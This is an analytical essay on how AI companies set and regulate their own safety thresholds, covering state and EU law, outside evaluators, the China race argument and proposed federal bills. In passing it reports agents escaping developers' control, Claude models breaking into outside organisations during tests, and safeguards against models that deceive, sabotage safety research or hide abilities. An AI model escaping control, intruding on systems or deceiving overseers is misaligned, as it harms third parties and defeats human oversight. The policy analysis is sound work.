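Anterola and colleagues argue that a common unit would let outside auditors hold every company to the same minimum while leaving each free to be stricter. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are very uncertain. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, success rates and release factors. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. They suggest measuring the speed of AI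 progress instead for the automation of AI research, and they think one such threshold could already cover the language of all three companies.

Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't explain why companies that all worry about cyberattacks can't agree on what they are measuring.

### Who tests the models

A risk threshold is useful only if tests can reliably show whether a model has crossed it. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. This is the most direct way to measure how much the model helps, but it is slower than an automated test.

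The reviewers also found almost no independent checks on the companies' own tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which gives testers a reason to please the company, though it doesn't make their results wrong. Other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. That is too late for risks such as theft or loss of control, which can arise inside the company.

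One reviewer directly accused companies of safety washing, complaining that they present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions, make this easy to do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem but uses the word more narrowly, to mean presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as an improvement in safety.

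The 2024 paper "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" compared how dozens of language models ranked on each safety benchmark with how they ranked on general capability. Each model's capability score combined its results on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted mix of results that best captures how the models differ. The two rankings matched closely for many safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness. The match was much weaker for tests of whether a model flatters its users or resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models looked more dangerous.

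A safety benchmark that closely tracks general capability can still be useful, because a model that gives fewer false answers is better for its users whatever the cause. But a company can't cite the higher score as evidence that its safety work succeeded, since a bigger model would probably have scored higher anyway. The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms rely partly on safety benchmarks, and its reviewers warned that passing them showed little more than "basic functionality".

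In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI described its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

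This kind of access can matter a good deal. An unredacted report let METR calculate how close Anthropic had come to its threshold for AI research in the summer. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners answer to a public authority that can order a bank to change course, while both AI companies still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

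## Laws that require a safety framework but let the company set the threshold

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law does not limit how much risk a framework may accept, so each company still chooses its own threshold. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union (EU) has given its regulator stronger powers, but its rules also start from criteria that each company writes for itself.

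California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable damage, even if the developer's own policy allowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Who sets the threshold and who can stop a release

SB 1047's successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

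| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final version) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The law, as "unreasonable risk" | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must justify it |
| Who tests | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, with outside evaluators in some cases |
| Who can block a release | A court, at the attorney general's request | Nobody, on grounds of risk | Nobody, on grounds of risk | The European Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |
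| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. But a risk threshold also needs a likelihood, and SB 53 leaves that to the developer. A company that acted when a model raised the yearly chance of such a disaster by 1 in 100,000 and a company that waited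 until the increase was 1 in 100 could both comply.

The EU code also explicitly lets companies set the threshold. In Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, companies promise to begin by "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and then decide for themselves whether to proceed. However, the code requires more than California does. A company must justify its criteria, send its framework to the Commission's AI Office, keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", and record how and why it made each change. An official who finds the justification poor therefore has grounds to object, but no agreed number to measure it against.

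California's SB 1047 set no numerical risk threshold. A developer would first have judged whether its own model's risk was reasonable, and a court might later have disagreed. A 2024 analysis for the California State Assembly stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime, so no official would have approved models in advance. Still, a company could not have made an unreasonable risk lawful by rewriting its safety policy.

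The maximum fines also differ greatly. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. Most of those fines would have applied only after harm had occurred or become imminent. The EU's maximum is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size.

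### What changed between drafts, and who asked for it

An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications and issued safety standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, asking him to drop the division and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators did both the next month. They also changed the standard for developers to reasonable care, which Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* calls the default standard in common law. Anthropic's influence on these changes is unusually easy to document because of its letter.

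Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes Newsom's veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it imposed strict standards on large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Both explanations could be true, but the industry's opposition alone does not prove that it caused the veto.

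Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. That month, a California State Assembly committee strengthened the bill by adding a duty to disclose capability thresholds and report when a model passed them, but narrowed it by excluding companies with revenue below $100 million from the definition of a large developer, to spare small startups.

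By September, legislators had dropped SB 53's outside audits, cut its top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised its revenue threshold to $500 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, reported that California had made significant changes at the request of powerful AI developers. That is some evidence of the industry's influence, but it doesn't show which company obtained which change. SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* reports that Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill at first and that Anthropic endorsed it.

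In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards, to avoid duplicated and inconsistent rules, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*. The letter did not name SB 53.

New York's bill changed more abruptly. Legislators passed their own text in the summer of 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a complete rewrite that was almost a copy of SB 53, according to City & State. Legislative leaders won back some provisions before Hochul signed the bill in December. Andrews says in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. A governor might have wanted to match California's rules even without that pressure, so the similar wording is weak evidence of lobbying in New York.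 But because Hochul used SB 53 as her template, concessions that companies had won in California reached New York too.

Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York still went further than California in two ways. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days and shortens the deadline only when there is an imminent risk of death. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, which could eventually make the frameworks more specific.

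In Europe, the important change came in the third draft of the code, in March 2025. This draft removed key performance indicators, and developers were to define their own criteria for acceptable risk (LexisNexis, 2025). The European Commission (2025) presented the draft as simpler and clearer. The drafters had taken comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, so the timing alone does not show that companies asked for these changes.

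### How good the companies' reasons were

Companies and their trade groups argued that safety science was immature, that compliance would be costly and that conflicting state rules would make matters worse. The first argument has the most support. Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists, who agreed that nobody had reliable methods for estimating these risks. That is a good reason not to write a probability into a statute, but a weaker reason to drop audits, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

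Compliance costs are a fair argument for exempting small companies, which the revenue thresholds do, but they cannot explain the lower fines. A company covered by SB 53's main duties has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of it.

Avoiding conflicting rules is a reason to give every state the same law, but not to make that law weak. New York could have kept its stricter text, and California could have copied it. Instead, the first state to legislate did so after negotiations with the industry, and its law determined how strict the next state's would be. Companies also hoped that Congress would replace the state laws with a single federal standard.

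### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model reached High and would treat it as though it did. Fortune reported that the company put safeguards in place against criminal misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

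The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about a different set of safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as protections in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required them for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53 as well as its own policy.

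OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

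A court would have to interpret the framework before it could decide whether OpenAI had obeyed it. If a High rating was enough to require the safeguards, the autonomy tests are irrelevant and OpenAI has a serious problem. If the framework also required long-range autonomy, the case depends on those tests. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project argued that the company could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help.

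Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so Calvin has an interest in seeing it enforced. But the timing of OpenAI's clarification is awkward whichever interpretation is right. SB 53 would have allowed the company to amend the framework before the launch. Instead, outsiders learned of the narrower interpretation from a document published with the product.

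The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine over the release is publicly known. OpenAI's interpretation has therefore prevailed in practice, though no court has approved it. The EU code deals with this problem more directly by requiring that commitments be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute site. California's courts may reason similarly, but a company can argue that it promised only what it wrote.

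### Why a precise promise is a legal risk

Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test every new model within 30 days, and another promises outside tests "where appropriate". If both release a model and wait 60 days for outside testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine. A lawyer would probably advise the first company to copy the second's wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made much the same point about SB 53, saying it requires little more than that a company adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, follow it and describe it honestly.

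It is hard to show that this incentive has already weakened a framework. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing could be a coincidence. There is better evidence that companies write documents with the new laws in mind. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework the day the Illinois House passed a similar bill, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes it as expressly designed to fit the three states' requirements. Anthropic also keeps a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If companies can leave their more ambitious promises out of their compliance documents, regulators may find it harder to enforce the promises that won public approval.

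SB 53 has advantages over a purely voluntary framework. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance, protects employees who report dangers, and requires a company to follow its own framework, though the company can still revise it. The law makes it riskier for a company to engage in safety washing by advertising a rule and quietly ignoring it, but does little about a company that advertises a loose rule and follows it.

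### Auditing the company's own rules

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, a requirement that California had removed. The audits start in January 2028 and check whether a company has followed its framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. They should make violations easier to find, but the company still writes the framework. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the law would force private auditors into "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The concern is reasonable if a framework contains phrases like "sufficiently minimize". Companies could reduce it by writing clearer rules, though the fines give them a reason not to.

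The politics had shifted by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and tighter cybersecurity. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and matched measures OpenAI had already adopted. The proposed rules would set a minimum for every developer, which SB 53 mostly fails to do, but each company would still set its own risk threshold.

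California passed two laws on auditors in September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". The laws regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require any AI company to commission one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may help a company limit its liability, which gives it some reason to volunteer. Newsom has since asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws, and has raised the possibility of placing government-approved auditors inside the companies.

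A separate lawsuit could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that another California law violates its right to free speech by compelling it to disclose training data. A lower court refused to suspend that law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for SpaceXAI could threaten the other three laws because they also compel disclosure.

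### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older, more general laws, accusing it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the case centres on the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, but the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, which can include violations of other statutes.

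Part of California's case against OpenAI resembles an accusation of safety washing, because Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer had found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

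The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. That would come to $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, although a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could impose safeguards that OpenAI had not chosen for itself, which SB 53 does not do.

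### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had reported that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. Both companies had signed the code of practice. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the AI Office asked them for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

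The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined either company.

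The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the European market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also cite Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development. Some lawyers still doubt that the Act covers models still being tested, so that question could decide a case before anyone examines the companies' safeguards.

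If the Commission gets past that obstacle, it can ask whether the companies followed their own frameworks and whether they assessed the danger well enough. That makes the EU's powers over company-set thresholds the strongest now in force, but using them takes expertise. When the code came out in 2025, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay enough to recruit leading specialists. A formal case would also be politically difficult, since President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

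## The race with China as an argument in US federal policy

Congress has not yet passed a law on the safety of advanced AI, and opponents of such a law often argue that it would help China. This is the arms-race argument, the claim that safety requirements must be light because a rival would otherwise win. The argument holds only if China is close behind the United States, testing takes enough time to matter, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of releasing American models sooner.

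### How the argument entered federal policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming paper, dates American fears of losing to China in AI to 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

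The argument became more prominent in 2025. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In March, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that China came up in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's use of the argument to support everything it asked for is a reason for some suspicion, but the argument could still be correct.

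The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan calls for reducing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from making their own rules. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* cast doubt on whether the administration had the power to free companies from state laws. Only Congress could clearly do that, and Republicans there had already tried, with a proposal in Trump's tax bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the proposal "too blunt" and asked for a federal disclosure standard instead, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported in June. The proposal failed, and in December negotiators left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *The problem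 with DeepSeek*.

The industry also spent money on elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns). By the spring of 2026 it had raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs. New York and Illinois still passed safety laws.

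### How far behind China is

American politicians have overestimated a rival before. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. A lead in AI is easier to check because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release.

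Several groups have estimated the gap in months. The table draws on Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, and on The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which covers tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* gives the one by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Amodei's figure comes from Mathur. Some estimates compare countries, while others compare open models with closed ones, which is relevant because many of the best open models are Chinese.

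| Source of estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months on average since January |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
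| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models and leading closed American models | Just over 4 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Generally 6 to 12 months |

In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, beat the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based the broad claim in its headline on this narrow result. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, cited the new Chinese models as a reason not to slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI was more cautious. Its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

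Percentages can make the gap between US and Chinese AI look smaller than it is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found it had "largely closed". But a percentage depends on the scale of the test. In early 2026, Epoch AI found a four-month gap, equal to 8 points on an index where leading models score above 150. That is only about 5%, but it is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

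China is close behind the United States by most measures, though an American lead of four to eight months is long enough for some tests. American companies and officials often describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It is less clear that the Chinese government is trying to win that race. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power for one large effort. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a company could do so without a national plan.

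### How much time testing takes

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost about $25 million. Training the next leading model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies thought the full cost, including complexity, staff and delay, might be nearer 1%. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips could add another 1%. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, so a 2% cost from safety rules would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

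These are rough estimates of cost, not measurements of delay, and the blog's author supports AI safety measures. The estimates would have to be far too low to support the arms-race argument, because decisions about chips matter much more. The same post cites a forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales of advanced chips to China.

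Sacks opposed strict safety rules because of the race with China but also wanted looser controls on chip exports. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. He may be right, but his approach means accepting a smaller US lead now for a benefit later, which is also what supporters of safety testing propose.

Recent delays have been short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after finding that it could not rule out the highest danger level. In June 2026, federal export restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. A delay before release also usually hurts the company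 more than the country, because the company's researchers can keep using the model while the public waits.

Repeated delays to development could eliminate the American lead even if a single delay would not. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American companies produce a new generation of models every six months, and Chinese companies follow seven months behind at the same pace. One three-month delay would cut the lead to four months, and the same delay in every generation would eliminate it by the third. In practice the lead would probably shrink more slowly, since other research would continue during the wait and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Still, the premise about time is a much stronger argument against a long wait in every generation than against a few weeks of testing.

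Chinese developers have rules to follow too. Since August 2023, China has generally required companies offering chatbots to its public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly concern what chatbots may say, so they are weak evidence that China checks for catastrophic risks. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its report mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer acknowledged that this strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners, since dangerous models might soon exist anyway. That argument applies the reasoning behind a competitor clause to a whole country, and it has the same weakness. Chinese companies may also be changing. Tom's Hardware notes that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study risks from more capable AI.

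### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

The arms-race argument is more serious when it concerns political freedom rather than market share. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. AI could also let a government watch every citizen and command drones that would obey orders human soldiers might refuse, which could make repression permanent. Anthropic made a similar case in May, with a scenario in which China overtakes the United States and the best models enable "automated repression at scale".

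If Amodei is right, undemocratic control of advanced AI is itself a safety failure, and testing a model would not reveal it. A model could pass every test for bioweapons and loss of control and still work reliably for a dictator.

The danger of a Chinese lead has to be weighed against the danger that faster release creates. Suppose skipping a test lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 0.5 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 points. Skipping it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than 2.5 times as bad as a Chinese lead. Nobody has reliable figures for either change. But an American lead is little protection against a model that escapes human control, since such a model could do as much harm whoever built it.

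Talk of a race can also make the race more dangerous. In the game-theory model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take less care the more they dislike the idea of a rival winning. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan's first line made it hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how each country's fear could justify the other's.

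Undemocratic control could also arise in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control huge data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In June he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with such powerful AI on their own. Concern about undemocratic power is therefore a good reason to restrict China's access to chips, but not to let an American company decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

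### The White House Accord

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to Alberto, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Trump refused. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", using the race argument against companies that had once promoted it.

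Trump offered a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
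- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the system

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord with a June order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release.

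CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies accepted some deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

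These dates make the Accord easier to check than most safety frameworks, since outsiders will know in January whether a company has named an auditor. It will be harder for them to judge how meaningful the audit is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. It asks auditors to check that a company's controls work as intended, so a company can pass even if its controls are designed to do little. It also doesn't set a limit on risk or let anyone stop a release. Amodei welcomed the Accord but still wanted a federal law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

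### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

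Independent evaluators registered with the department would test the models and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

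The blogger thezvi criticized Anthropic's draft AI bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accusing the company of giving up important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable". He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, but found it weaker overall. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt dangerous models, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes, and would give officials much more power to write detailed rules.

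Bullock also gave the best defence of Anthropic's caution, which is that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a broad power to shut down its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and restricted its models in June. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection. But a judge could apply a strict limit on risk as easily as a loose one, so this worry does not explain why the danger had to be imminent.

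Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government work, replied that the draft was meant for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. In remarks that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the section on state laws and said that some ideas from Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language. That explains why the draft has no rules on the pace of development, but not why it differs from what Amodei had asked for in June.

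### What a regulator could stop

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing down. It proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and safeguards that depend on a model's abilities. The table compares this proposal with Anthropic's two earlier positions.

| | Amodei's essay, June | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
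|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Release, including of models already released | Release or use | Release, training and use inside the company |
| When it could act | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above a threshold without matching safeguards |
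| Who would decide | The government, with protections against political favouritism | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked | A regulator |
| Who would test | A government agency or private bodies it authorised | Registered evaluators, whom companies could pay | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| State laws | States keep full authority unless federal law is strong | Some overridden | States could go further in most areas |

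Suppose an evaluator finds that a model triples the chance that a novice could build a biological weapon. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that an attack was imminent, which would be hard if nobody was known to be planning one. A regulator could stop the model under the November proposal if it considered the added risk unacceptable.

The fourth area of risk in the June essay was AI that automates AI research. Anthropic left it off the draft bill's list of reasons to block a model. On 10 November, less than four weeks after the leak, the company announced that it had met its own threshold for that risk. The November essay returns to the subject and proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, so that people would have time to study the new model.

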